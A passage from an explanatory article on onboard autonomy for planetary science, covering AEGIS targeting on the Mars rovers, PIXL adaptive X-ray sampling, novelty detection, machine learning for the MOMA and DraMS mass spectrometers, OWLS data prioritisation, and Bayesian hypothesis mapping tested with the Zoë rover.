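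Opportunity used AEGIS to aim its high-resolution colour camera. In the first complete run, in March 2010, operators asked for large, dark rocks near a young crater called Concepción. The ten highest-ranked candidates all matched the request, and the rover photographed the first of them.

Estlin and Bornstein's team lists some less successful runs among the first sixteen. In one, the software reached its time limit before it found anything. In another, the rover had stopped early in an unexpected place, and the picture showed mainly soil and the rover's tracks. AEGIS selected pieces of compressed soil in the tracks. Wheels had sometimes uncovered interesting material, so a track could be a reasonable target, but nobody had requested one for this run.

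### What the Curiosity results measure

Curiosity's scientists began using AEGIS, software that lets the rover pick its own research targets, in May 2016. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017) reports that over the next 2.5 kilometres of driving, AEGIS selected outcrop, the material the scientists most wanted, in more than 93% of cases. The expected figure without intelligent targeting was about 24%. Every measurement produced usable chemical data.

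The 24% figure is a fair comparison because, before AEGIS, operators sometimes had Curiosity fire its laser at a fixed angle after a drive, without choosing a target. According to Francis, about half of those shots hit soil.

The 93% figure measures how reliably AEGIS picked the kind of target people had asked for, not whether those targets led to discoveries. AEGIS would succeed by this measure if it picked a piece of outcrop with the same chemistry as the previous ten, and fail if it picked a loose stone containing a rare mineral.

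In its first four years, AEGIS selected the preferred material in more than 86% of cases, compared with less than 20% expected from firing the laser blind. Both figures are slightly lower than in the earlier results, which covered a shorter period, perhaps because the later terrain contained less of what the scientists wanted.

AEGIS also increased the amount of data Curiosity collected. The rover's average rose from 255 laser shots per sol to 311 after the program came into use, though other changes in how people ran the rover between the two periods may have contributed.

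Some rocks that AEGIS selected had unusual chemistry that their appearance did not suggest. On sol 1612, it selected a rock with the highest chlorine content ChemCam had ever measured, and on sol 1662, it selected one with unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron. The program had no information about the chemistry of either rock beforehand. Scientists noticed the results and planned further measurements.

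The team also uses ordinary results to save time. Francis and Estlin give the example of a stop with three kinds of rock within reach. If AEGIS has already measured one of them before planning begins, the scientists can spend the next session on the other two.

### Half the targets on a long drive

Perseverance made its first AEGIS measurements on two rocks on 18 May 2022, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022). AEGIS became more important as the rover began to drive farther, because a long drive leaves less of the sol for measuring targets that people have chosen at the starting point.

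In 2024, the rover spent 83 sols driving 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, where it later examined rocks for possible evidence of ancient life. Its operators included AEGIS in 45 of the 48 plans they wrote for this drive. AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser, and people chose the rest. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target.

These numbers measure how much of a chemical survey can continue when scientists have little chance to pick rocks. The two sets of 56 may not have been equally useful, because a scientist can choose a rock to answer a particular question, while AEGIS can only apply its profile. *Space AI* (2025) describes the software as a "bounded extension of the science plan" for times when people on Earth cannot take part.

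Measurements from AEGIS have also influenced where Perseverance goes. At one site, they showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for. The team judged this evidence sufficient to drive on without taking time to collect a sample.

### The hydrated silica find

One target that AEGIS selected on Perseverance led to a significant geological finding involving hydrated silica. Silica is the compound of silicon and oxygen that makes up quartz, and hydrated silica, such as opal, also contains water. Hydrated silica usually forms where rock has been in contact with plenty of water for a long time. On Earth, silica-rich rocks contain some of the oldest known microscopic fossils, so such rocks are promising places to look for traces of life on Mars.

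On sol 910, in September 2023, Perseverance finished a drive shortly after entering an area called the Margin Unit. AEGIS selected a pale, shiny, partly buried stone about five centimetres across. Beck, Beyssac and colleagues (2025), in *From hydrated silica to quartz*, report that it was close to pure silica. It was the first such rock the mission had found. SuperCam's infrared measurements showed that the stone contained water and had a spectrum resembling that of chalcedony, a form of silica made of very fine quartz crystals.

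Perseverance later examined five more silica-rich targets. One contained opal. The other four were loose stones near the crater rim, and AEGIS had chosen one of them. Another of the four, which people had chosen, was the first rock made mainly of quartz to be clearly detected on Mars.

Beck and colleagues propose that hot water flowing underground deposited all three types of silica at different depths and temperatures. The impact that formed Jezero crater may have supplied the heat. This history remains uncertain because the rocks were all loose, and the scientists could not establish where they had formed.

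AEGIS aimed the laser at the first of these rocks at a time when no person could have done so. It probably chose the stone because its pale colour fits Perseverance's default profile. Scientists, not the software, identified the silica and recognised its importance, by comparing SuperCam's measurements with thousands of earlier ones and with minerals on Earth. People might have found the stone themselves if the rover had stayed long enough, but it often moves on before they can study everything nearby.

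### Soil, low Sun and missing targets

Perseverance's default profile works less well where there is no outcrop and the loose stones are few, small or dark. Rockster may draw an outline around a patch of pale soil between the stones. The patch scores well because it is bright, and the laser fires at it. Rough soil seems to cause this more often, probably because it contains more edges that the algorithm can join into a closed shape.

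Francis and colleagues report that such cases are a small minority. The measurements are still useful, since the team sometimes chooses to study soil. But AEGIS has counted the soil as a suitable target, so someone has to check the images and data to see what the laser hit.

Sometimes AEGIS selects nothing because every candidate is too small, out of range or at an uncertain distance. The rover then skips the laser measurement, which misses a chance to collect data but doesn't produce misleading data.

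Low Sun caused one of these failures. AutoNav had finished a drive with the rover on a slope, which tilted its west-facing camera upwards, and the Sun appeared in the picture. Rockster found very few candidates in the poor light, and AEGIS rejected them all because it could not measure their distances reliably. For the following drives, operators pointed the camera farther from the west. AEGIS could not learn from the failure and make that change itself.

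### Noticing what nobody asked for

AEGIS can only search for features that someone has thought to include in a profile, whereas field geologists also notice things they were not looking for. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist*, by McGuire, Diaz-Martinez and colleagues, compares two finds from the Apollo missions to the Moon. The crew of Apollo 15 had trained to look for ancient crystalline rocks, which a profile could have described in advance, and found one later named the Genesis Rock. On Apollo 17, the geologist Harrison Schmitt noticed some orange soil because it looked unlike anything else he had seen there. A profile could not have described this soil in advance. It turned out to be tiny glass beads, probably from a volcano.

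Novelty detection can make software respond to the second kind of find. It gives a high score to anything that differs from what the rover has seen before, without needing a description of what to look for. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) tested several novelty detection methods on pictures that Curiosity had already taken for AEGIS.

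One method, called an Isolation Forest, repeatedly divides a collection of candidate rocks at random until each rock is alone. It might first separate the rocks above a certain brightness and then divide each group by size. An unusual rock tends to need fewer divisions, much as a very tall person is easy to separate from a crowd by height. The program repeats the process 100 times and uses the average number of divisions to measure novelty.

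Other methods make a compact summary of earlier pictures and try to rebuild each new one from it. A large error means the new picture contains something the summary does not cover. Another method, Local RX, compares each pixel with those around it, which makes it good at finding thin, pale veins in darker rock.

For the test, Francis marked 108 candidates that the Curiosity team might have considered new or interesting at the time. The researchers used 28 sols on which at least one of these was in view. Each method could choose two candidates per sol and find at most 54 of the marked targets. The Isolation Forest found 34, Local RX found 33, AEGIS's normal ranking found 23, and random choices found an average of 14.5.

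The advantage over AEGIS depends heavily on which features the software uses. The Isolation Forest found 34 when it used measurements of brightness and shape, but 23, the same number as AEGIS, when it used simple brightness statistics. The test also relied on one person's judgement of what was new. Every sol in the test had something novel, so it could not show how often the methods would waste a measurement on a sol with nothing new.

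Some of the mistakes show how novelty differs from scientific value. On one sol, several methods selected a piece of the right layered rock, but that piece was partly covered with sand and farther away than two others. The laser would probably have hit the sand. On another sol, Rockster had drawn one outline around several ordinary rocks, and the novelty methods ranked it highly because its shape was unusual.

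Wagstaff and colleagues suggest using novelty detection alongside AEGIS, so that the rover examines one target that fits the scientists' profile and another chosen for its novelty. If the rover had time for only one, a novel target with a high enough score could replace the requested one. People would have to set the threshold score, and so decide how much requested data to give up for the chance of a surprise. The researchers had not yet tested whether the methods would run within the rover's memory and speed limits. NASA JPL's 2026 description of AEGIS does not list a novelty mode.

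Better ranking cannot help if Rockster fails to outline the object. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on images of Lebanon and Littleton, two large meteorites that Curiosity had passed. None of the methods selected the meteorites in the grey navigation images, because Rockster had not outlined them. Even people find them hard to see in those images. All the methods selected the meteorites in colour images from Mastcam, but two meteorites are too few to show how much colour would help in general.

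Novelty detection can also help people on Earth. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (Horton, Kerner and colleagues, 2021) describes adding it to a tool that Curiosity's staff use to review new images. A false alarm in that tool wastes a few moments of someone's attention rather than a measurement on Mars.

### The Cyborg Astrobiologist

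A European-led team tested novelty detection at field sites using its "Cyborg Astrobiologist," a person carrying a camera and a wearable computer. Because the person did the walking, the researchers could study the image software without building a robot that could cross rough ground.

The first version looked for rare features within a single picture. It grouped the pixels by colour and brightness, and gave the highest scores to the groups with the fewest pixels. In February 2004, the team tried it on red sandstone near Riba de Santiuste in Spain. The software picked out white spots where the rock had lost its iron, a pale mineral crust, and parts of some fossil roots. A geologist later marked the interesting points in the same pictures. The computer's choices agreed with the geologist's 68% of the time, and it missed 32% of the geologist's points.

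Something rare in one picture may be common across the whole site, so the next version of the software kept a record of colours from earlier pictures. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* (McGuire, Gross and colleagues, 2009) describes how the software divided each picture into areas of similar colour and reduced the average colour of each area to an 18-digit binary code. A small neural network compared the code with those already stored. If the code was unfamiliar, the software marked the area as novel and added its colour to the record.

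The team tested this version with a microscope at a second Spanish site in 2005. In the eighteenth picture, the software marked the red, millimetre-wide spore-bearing parts of a lichen as new, and in the next it treated similar red spots as familiar. In Utah in 2009, with a mobile phone camera, the software needed three to six pictures before it treated ground of one colour as familiar. It again picked out lichens reliably, in both sunlight and shade.

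The method learns quickly because it stores little about each object. It detected that the lichen's red was new, but it had no information linking the colour to a living thing. It also marked sharp shadows as novel when the Sun was low or the ground was rough. A person could recognise at once that a shadow was not worth measuring, but the software had only the shadow's colour and brightness as data.

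## Changing a measurement while it is being made

PIXL, the X-ray spectrometer on Perseverance's arm, can spend extra time on the parts of a rock whose chemistry matches rules sent from Earth. AEGIS, by contrast, selects rocks by their appearance. In *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (2024), Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues say they believe PIXL's adaptive sampling was the first time a spacecraft had made a decision on another planet by analysing composition in real time. Researchers are also developing software for mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass and can use up the sample. That software has so far run only on Earth.

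### A night's scan

Before most PIXL scans, the rover grinds a flat patch into the rock to expose its interior. Shortly before sunset on the next sol, the arm holds PIXL about 25 millimetres above the surface, and the scan runs overnight. PIXL directs X-rays at a spot roughly an eighth of a millimetre wide. Each element in that spot emits X-rays at characteristic energies, and two detectors count them for ten seconds. Small struts then move the instrument to the next point, and the scan continues back and forth across the patch.

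A common scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres in 2,337 points and takes about ten hours. Ten seconds at each point is enough to map the main elements but often too short to measure scarce ones well. Adding 30 seconds at every point would lengthen the scan by more than 19 hours. Operators cannot choose the best points in advance, because many of the mineral grains they care about are smaller than the X-ray spot and the arm cannot aim the instrument precisely enough to hit one.

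The team instead sets aside 22.5 minutes for 45 extra measurements of 30 seconds each, which the software assigns as the scan proceeds. In the same time, the instrument could measure only 135 more ordinary points, which would enlarge the map by about 6%.

### From a spectrum to a decision

Each spectrum is a list of X-ray counts in 4,096 energy channels. PIXL's software adds the counts from the two detectors and condenses them into 22 numbers called pseudo-intensities. Each number represents the signal strength in a band around the energy of one element, such as phosphorus or iron. For most bands, the software also subtracts an estimate of the background and adjusts for the overall count rate.

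The software then compares the 22 numbers with its rules, of which it can hold up to 32. Most rules are lists of 22 coefficients. If w is the rule and p is the list of pseudo-intensities, the software makes a longer measurement when

(w · p) / (|w| |p|) > T

The dot product w · p is the sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₂p₂₂. The length |p| is the square root of p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₂², and |w| is calculated the same way for the rule. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives a number between −1 and 1, which is high when the two lists have similar patterns. T is the threshold.

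Suppose a spectrum had only three numbers, for phosphorus, calcium and iron, and a rule for phosphate minerals had the coefficients (2, 1, −2). The length of this coefficient vector is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The table shows the results of applying the rule to three invented points with a threshold of zero, the value used in PIXL's machine-learning rules.

| Point | Phosphorus, calcium, iron | Dot product | Divided by the lengths | Longer measurement? |
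|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphate grain | 6, 6, 3 | 12 + 6 − 6 = 12 | 12 / (3 × 9) = 0.44 | Yes |
| Iron-rich rock | 1, 4, 8 | 2 + 4 − 16 = −10 | −10 / (3 × 9) = −0.37 | No |
| Faint trace of phosphate | 2, 2, 1 | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 | Yes |

The first and third points get the same score, although the third point's signal is only one-third as strong. The score depends on the proportions between elements, not the total amount. A real rule can therefore trigger on a point that contains less of a mineral than the scientists wanted.

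When a rule triggers, PIXL measures the same point for another 30 seconds, making 40 in total. X-rays arrive at random, so their count varies, but the variation grows more slowly than the count. If the detectors count 100 X-rays from an element in ten seconds, a repeat measurement will typically differ by about 10, the square root of 100, so the signal is ten times the noise. In 40 seconds, they count about 400 with a typical variation of 20, so the signal is 20 times the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the measuring time, so doubling it again would take 160 seconds.

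### Rules from earlier rocks

Scientists build the rules from PIXL's earlier scans. After each scan, they use modelling software on Earth to estimate each compound's percentage by weight at every point. The rover doesn't have this software, so a rule has to approximate the software's results with simple arithmetic.

To make a rule for chromium oxide, the team picks a percentage and labels every past point +1 if it contained more than that and −1 if it contained less. A program then searches for the 22 coefficients that best reproduce the labels across tens of thousands of points. Rules trained at a lower percentage generally find a larger share of the wanted points, but even a small change in the percentage can greatly alter the number of false alarms. The team made 27 candidate rules and chose the one trained at 2.25%.

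The engineers test candidate rules in a simulation that runs the rover's own software on old data from Mars. When they gave the simulation the rules that were on the rover when the data was collected, it produced long measurements at exactly the same points as PIXL had.

Some of the resulting rules are easy to understand. Phosphorus has the largest coefficient in the phosphate rule. The rule for titanium oxide gives the most weight to the band for cerium, because titanium and cerium X-rays overlap there. Lawson and colleagues call the carbonate rule "somewhat inscrutable", since no single element dominates it. For copper and zirconium, the team used a simpler test that triggers on a sudden jump in the element's signal.

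This method needs past examples of whatever the scientists want to find. For compounds that PIXL had not yet measured, the team at first derived rules from diagrams that separate minerals by the proportions of three ingredients. The team replaced these rules with machine-learning ones as data accumulated.

### How often the rules were right

The rules that PIXL began using on sol 847 came from scans made between sols 125 and 751, so their performance up to sol 921 is a test on new rocks. The table compares the rules' choices with the scientists' later estimates for more than 13,300 points.

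| Rule | Points above the chosen percentage | Found by the rule | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 128 | 126 (98%) | 19 |
| Phosphorus oxide | 58 | 54 (93%) | 22 |
| Titanium oxide | 29 | 25 (86%) | 31 |
| Carbonates | 556 | 68 (12%) | 85 |

Lawson and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.7% for every rule, so few of the unwanted points triggered a long measurement. However, PIXL has only about 45 long measurements per scan, so the share taken at the right points also matters. That share was 87% for the chromium rule, 45% for titanium and 44% for carbonates. Some of the false positives were points that contained the mineral in smaller amounts.

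The carbonate rule did badly because PIXL cannot detect X-rays from carbon. Scientists infer carbonates from other elements, partly by comparing the signals from the two detectors. The rule could not use that comparison because the rover's software adds the two signals together before the rule is applied.

The rover also does not record which rule triggered a measurement, so the team had to run every rule separately on Earth to compile these results.

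### What the extra time changed

The extra time was most useful for phosphates and spinels, a group of oxide minerals that can be rich in chromium or titanium. Both usually occur as small, scattered grains that preserve clues to how a rock formed. In a scan of a rock called Lake Haiyaha, three chromium-rich grains covered only nine points, or 0.4% of the map. PIXL's choices increased the time spent on the spinels there from 90 seconds to 270.

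To measure the benefit, the scientists added up the spectra from all the points of one mineral, first with only the short measurements and then with the long ones included. For the phosphates in one scan of Dragon's Egg Rock, the estimate of phosphorus oxide fell from 10.4% to 7.9%, and the estimate of calcium oxide fell from 10.6% to 8.9%. These changes were larger than the stated errors, but part of the difference may come from the mix of grains, because the second total gives more weight to the points that triggered a rule.

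Longer measurements also corrected false detections of elements. In the Lake Helene scan, the short measurements seemed to show zinc and yttrium in the spinels. With the extra time, the measured amounts of both fell below the level PIXL can detect. Longer measurements also removed false detections of zirconium and selenium from other scans. Without these corrections, a geologist might have tried to explain an enrichment that did not exist.

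Most of the compositions stayed the same within their errors. Scientists had also hoped to find trace elements such as cerium and strontium in the phosphates, since these can help reconstruct a rock's history, but the longer measurements did not reveal any.

### Carbonates, false copper and an exhausted budget

The extra time did almost nothing to improve the measurement of carbonates. They were so common in the rocks PIXL scanned that the ordinary measurements already added up to hours. In one scan, long measurements raised the total time on carbonates by 2%, from 12,320 to 12,620 seconds, and the estimated composition did not change. Yet the carbonate rule could use up much of the allowance for long measurements, accounting for 40 of the 60 in one scan. Lawson and colleagues suggest limiting or removing the rule where carbonates are abundant. People would have to make that change, because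 the software does not assess whether another carbonate measurement is worth making.

Many of the copper measurements were triggered by mistake. Crystals can diffract some of PIXL's X-rays, reflecting them in particular directions, and this can produce a peak that looks like one from an element. Scientists traced most of the copper triggers to diffraction by noticing that the peak was much taller in one detector than in the other. Only four points, all in one scan, had truly high copper. The software could not make the same check, again because it adds the two detectors' signals together first.

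*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PIXL as a demonstration of adaptive measurement. Adaptive measurement does not in itself establish the claims that the measurements support. In the copper results, for example, PIXL followed its rules correctly and gathered better data on those points, but a person still had to work out that most of them contained no unusual copper.

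The software also uses its limited number of long measurements in the order in which it reaches the points, so it can run out before the scan ends. In the second scan of Dragon's Egg Rock, it had used all 45 by point 1,254 of 2,581. The first of three points with zirconium came only 23 points later. Simulations showed that the zirconium rule would have triggered at all three. Zirconium minerals are among the rarest the team was looking for. Ten of the 12 scans made with these rules used all their long measurements, so this limitation probably matters often.

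### When a measurement uses up the sample

A wrong decision by PIXL wastes 30 seconds but does not alter the rock. Mass spectrometers on planetary missions, however, work with small samples that some measurements alter or destroy. Wang and colleagues point out that taking another spectrum may use few resources, but another step in preparing the sample may irreversibly change the evidence.

This problem will arise with the Mars Organic Molecule Analyzer (MOMA) on Rosalind Franklin, a European-led rover due for launch in 2028. The rover's drill will bring up material from as deep as two metres, where organic molecules have had more protection from radiation. MOMA can analyse this material in two ways. A laser can knock molecules off the sample's surface and give them an electric charge, so that a mass spectrometer can sort them by mass. Or an oven can heat the sample to release gases, which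 a long, narrow tube separates before they reach the mass spectrometer. The laser preserves some large molecules that heating may break apart.

Operators plan to use the laser first and send the results to Earth. *Science Autonomy and Space Science* (2022) explains that the science team may then have as little as 24 hours to choose the next step. The team could fire the laser at another spot, change the settings, or isolate one kind of molecule and break it apart to identify it. It could also send material to the oven or wait for a new sample. Laser spectra are complicated and slow to interpret, so NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has been developing machine learning to help the team choose in time.

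### What MOMA's software can recognise

The software learns from data collected with a working copy of MOMA at Goddard. By 2022, scientists had used this copy to test more than 300 solid samples and record over 500,000 spectra. Many of these came from engineering checks or had too much or too little signal. Removing them left about 40,000. The programmers then used algorithms to group similar spectra, and worked with mass spectrometry experts to decide which groups were scientifically useful.

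A neural network compares each new spectrum with the remaining examples and suggests a broad category, such as "pure mineral", and a specific material. The interface, which the team named "Customers Also Liked" after the shopping-site feature, also shows the most similar known spectrum and the settings used to record it. In one test on baked hematite, an iron oxide, the network gave "pure mineral" a score of 94.8% and "hematite" 100%. The better of two networks identified the right category 95% of the time and the right material 91%.

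These scores measure how well the networks recognise materials that scientists have already labelled. A Martian sample may contain a mixture that resembles none of them, and a network trained to choose from a fixed list will still rank something on the list highest. Showing the closest match lets a scientist judge whether its spectrum really resembles the sample's.

More examples would also help, but the mission depends on the working copy, and only a limited range of new samples can go through it. In *Augmenting sparse spaceflight mass spectra datasets for machine learning applications*, Da Poian, Hörst and colleagues (2025) tried making artificial spectra from about 30,000 real ones. To imitate how the instrument behaves, they moved or stretched a whole spectrum slightly, varied the heights of its peaks, or added noise. They rejected moving peaks independently because no physical process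 in the instrument would do this. MOMA's scientists checked the artificial spectra for realism.

The network sorted spectra into ten chemical families. With enough artificial data and training, its average success rate rose above 95%, with rare and common families weighted equally. Most of the benefit of adding artificial spectra came by the time they made up about 70% of the data. The researchers paid particular attention to false alarms, because wrongly labelling a spectrum as organic could lead the team to run an unnecessary oven experiment. Failing to recognise an organic spectrum could lead the team to abandon an important sample.

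Other researchers are looking for training data outside the mission. Garvin, Roussel and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a modified commercial laser mass spectrometer as a science analog*, made a laboratory instrument work more like MOMA to test samples quickly and build up reference data before launch. Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues (2025), in *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology*, describe work with data from SAM, the mass spectrometer suite inside Curiosity. That work showed that researchers can train a model on the plentiful data from commercial instruments and then adapt it to the smaller set from a space mission. It also showed that NASA's archives often lack details of how operators had set up the instrument.

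### From advice on Earth to control on Mars

NASA plans to start by running MOMA's software on Earth, where it will use data from the rover to help scientists decide what the rover does next. "The long-term dream is a highly autonomous mission," says Victoria Da Poian, who co-leads the software's development. In a later version, the instrument might adjust its own settings based on what scientists did with similar spectra.

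Nobody has shown that the present software could safely change a measurement while making it. An unfamiliar spectrum might come from something unexpected in the sample, poor laser settings or a fault in preparing the sample. The first could justify a further experiment, while the others call for repeating the measurement or checking the instrument. Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier's confidence is not enough to choose between these responses. The software would need separate tests of the actions it proposes and of how well it identifies materials.

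Limited computing power is another obstacle. Rosalind Franklin's LEON 2 processor, an older design with a record of working in space, limits the size of any model the rover could run. The Goddard team is investigating whether its networks could run alongside MOMA's flight software on a newer space processor.

Trust may be harder to establish. *Science Autonomy and Space Science* proposes a scale of "Trust Readiness Levels", modelled on NASA's scale for hardware maturity. To reach the higher levels, software would have to analyse samples unknown to it, on realistic equipment and within time limits. Da Poian, Theiling and their co-authors expect people to remain responsible for the final interpretation of any possible sign of life, however much of the earlier work machines do.

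### Plans for Dragonfly's mass spectrometer

NASA plans to send the Dragonfly Mass Spectrometer (DraMS), which builds on MOMA's design, to Saturn's moon Titan aboard the rotorcraft Dragonfly. A drill will collect samples of less than a gram, and DraMS will fire a laser at them or vaporise them in an oven, according to GPS Daily's *Dragonfly Mass Spectrometer could reveal chemistry leading to life on Titan*. The same concern about using up material therefore applies, and scientists on Earth will be much farther from the instrument.

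Machine learning for DraMS is at an earlier stage than for MOMA. In a 2023 presentation, Da Poian and Lyness still placed automation ideas for Dragonfly at the "brainstorm stage". A NASA staff page describes a researcher's plan to train models to recognise classes of organic compounds, using laser data similar to those DraMS will produce. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still regarded combining such models with DraMS as a future prospect.

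The hardware is further along. In March 2026, engineers attached the carousel that will deliver samples to DraMS, according to NASA's *Dragonfly Mass Spectrometer*. *NASA Administrator Visits Dragonfly Mass Spectrometer DraMS* (2026) reports that they were still building and testing the instrument in September. By 24 November, Dragonfly's science instruments had begun to arrive at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for installation, according to NASA (2026). Jspace News' *Dragonfly's seven science cameras installed for Titan* (2026) gives a launch date of July 2028 and an arrival in 2034. This schedule leaves years to develop software for use on Earth during the mission, but much less time to change what the spacecraft will carry.

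### Choosing which data to send home

Newer instruments can produce far more data than a distant spacecraft can transmit. Curiosity's SAM takes 50 readings a second and MOMA will take 50,000, while instruments designed for later missions may take millions. Software on such a spacecraft would have to choose which data to send as well as what to measure.

JPL's Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS) is a prototype set of instruments designed to look for microscopic life in water from icy moons such as Europa and Enceladus. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) estimates that these instruments could produce 10,000 times more raw data than the spacecraft could send to Earth.

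OWLS has separate programs for its instruments. HELM searches videos from a holographic microscope for particles that move as living cells might, rather than drifting with the water. FAME does similar work with a microscope that detects fluorescence, the glow that some molecules and dyes give off under light. ACME examines mass spectra. The programs turn raw data into small summaries that scientists on Earth can check.

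The software then has to rank the summaries. It estimates the quality of the data and describes how the observations differ. If it ranked them by quality alone, a spacecraft might use its whole data allowance on a hundred nearly identical pictures of the most common type of particle and never send the only picture of a rare one.

JPL's researchers tested the microscope software on simulated and laboratory data, and took OWLS to Mono Lake, a very salty lake in California. These tests show that the method can work with real water and microbes, but the software has not flown in space. Its mistakes would also be harder for people to correct than PIXL's. Scientists found PIXL's false copper readings because they had the full spectra from both detectors. If OWLS ranked the video of a living cell too low to send, scientists might never learn that the cell existed, unless the spacecraft also sent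 a few samples of the rejected data.

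## Deciding where to go next by testing geological hypotheses

AEGIS and PIXL follow rules about what a target should look like or contain, but they have no information about how a rock formed. A hypothesis map adds this information. It divides a field site into areas and lists the possible explanations for how each area formed, with a probability for each explanation. When a rover identifies a mineral, software updates the probabilities and sends the rover towards places where the explanation is still uncertain.

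Researchers have tested the method with a rover in Arizona and Utah. In Utah, the rover made many more stops per hour when the software chose them than when it waited for scientists, but the extra data did not change the geological conclusions. In Arizona, the software repeatedly identified the wrong origin because its table of minerals had a gap.

### From minerals to origins

*Planetary Robotic Exploration Driven by Science Hypotheses for Geologic Mapping* (Candela, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the hypothesis map and tested it on a mining district at Cuprite, Nevada. Routes that the software planned to gain the most information did better than routes planned without regard to the science. A follow-up at Cuprite, *Spatial Spectroscopic Models for Remote Exploration* (Thompson, Candela and colleagues, 2018), found that the model's classification of the ground broadly agreed with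 earlier mineral maps.

Noe Dobrea and colleagues then used the map to guide a rover. Their version is a stack of layers, one for each of six possible origins:

- sediment from rivers, lakes or seas
- salts and other minerals that form as water evaporates
- metamorphism, in which heat and pressure alter existing rock
- hydrothermal activity, in which hot water deposits or alters minerals
- soil formation and weathering
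- igneous activity, in which molten rock cools

Before each trial, scientists used aerial images to divide the site into units of similar-looking ground. The software treats all the ground in a unit as having the same origin, so a measurement at one spot changes the probabilities for the whole unit. The starting probabilities came from a spectrometer on an aircraft.

On the ground, the rover identifies minerals with a program called Tetracorder. Minerals absorb light at characteristic wavelengths, and Tetracorder compares the dips in a spectrum with those of hundreds of known minerals and mixtures. The software then looks up each mineral's possible origins in a table written by scientists. Calcite can form in so many ways that finding it hardly narrows the choice. A mineral with only one possible origin is much stronger evidence, as is a group of minerals that share an origin.

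### Bayes' rule with three origins

The software updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible origins of a unit, and m is a mineral that the rover has just found there, the new probability of origin Oᵢ is

P(Oᵢ | m) = P(m | Oᵢ) P(Oᵢ) / [P(m | O₁) P(O₁) + P(m | O₂) P(O₂) + …]

P(Oᵢ) is the probability before the measurement. P(m | Oᵢ), called the likelihood, is the chance of finding the mineral if the rock formed that way. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

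Suppose a unit has three possible origins and the rover finds kaolinite, a white clay mineral. The table uses invented numbers.

| Origin | Starting probability | Likelihood of kaolinite | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil formation | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Hydrothermal | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Lake or sea | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each by 0.41 gives the last column. Soil formation was already the most likely origin, and the kaolinite makes it more likely.

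Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one origin is certain. With three possible origins, it is highest when all are equally likely, at 1.58 bits. In the example, finding kaolinite reduces entropy from 1.49 to 1.07 bits.

Noe Dobrea and colleagues describe a simpler measure for choosing where to drive, the number of origins with a value above zero at each location. This count is three both for a unit with three equally likely origins and for one whose origins have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, although their entropies are 1.58 and 0.16 bits.

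### An origin that can never recover

Now suppose the scientists forgot to list soil formation as a source of kaolinite, and the software treats the missing entry as a likelihood of zero. The next table shows the effect of finding kaolinite twice and then a mineral that is nine times as likely in soil as in the other two settings.

| Origin | Start | After kaolinite | After more kaolinite | After the soil mineral |
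|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil formation | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydrothermal | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lake or sea | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first kaolinite reading permanently rules out the correct origin, soil. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood, so a likelihood of zero makes the new probability zero, and even strong later evidence for soil cannot raise it. A small likelihood, such as 0.01, would still mislead the software at first, but later evidence could correct the error.

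The faulty table also lowers the software's calculated uncertainty. After two kaolinite readings, the entropy is 0.42 bits, whereas a complete table would give 0.71 bits. A rover that drives to the most uncertain places would therefore be less likely to return to this unit, even though its answer there is wrong.

### Zoë and its three field sites

The trials used Zoë, a four-wheeled, solar-powered rover from Carnegie Mellon University. It is two metres long and can drive at one metre per second. Unlike a rover on Mars, Zoë had GPS to find its position and a processor fast enough that computing time rarely limited its work.

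Zoë's mast carried colour cameras and a spectrometer for visible and near-infrared light. A gamma-ray spectrometer collected data continuously. At the stops, people used a close-up camera, a portable X-ray instrument that identifies minerals by their crystal structure, and handheld spectrometers for ultraviolet, visible and infrared light. They loaded the visible and infrared readings onto the rover, which used them to update its map. The other data went only to the scientists.

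The science team had five specialists in geology and planetary spectroscopy, according to Noe Dobrea and colleagues. The team worked far from the site, received data by satellite and did not visit until it had finished its report. TREX (2022), the NASA-funded project that ran the trials, lists ten people on the science team for the Utah season, including students, and 14 in the field. A geologist outside the team surveyed each site independently so that the researchers could check the team's conclusions.

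The first season, in 2021, covered two sites in Arizona. The team used Black Point Lava Flow mainly for practice. It is mostly flat, with limestone, red sandstone and siltstone, and dark lava. Blue Canyon was much harder for both the rover and the scientists. Its rugged ground includes sandstone with kaolinite between the grains, coal beds, and dark shale that formed under the sea. In October 2022, the team moved to Yellow Cat Flat in Utah, where almost no vegetation covered the clay, siltstone and sandstone.

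### Three ways to run a field trip

The team explored each site in three ways. In the human-directed scenario, which imitated current Mars missions, scientists chose the stops and the routes between them. At each stop, the rover sent back data, which the scientists studied for hours. They could request contact measurements before sending the rover on.

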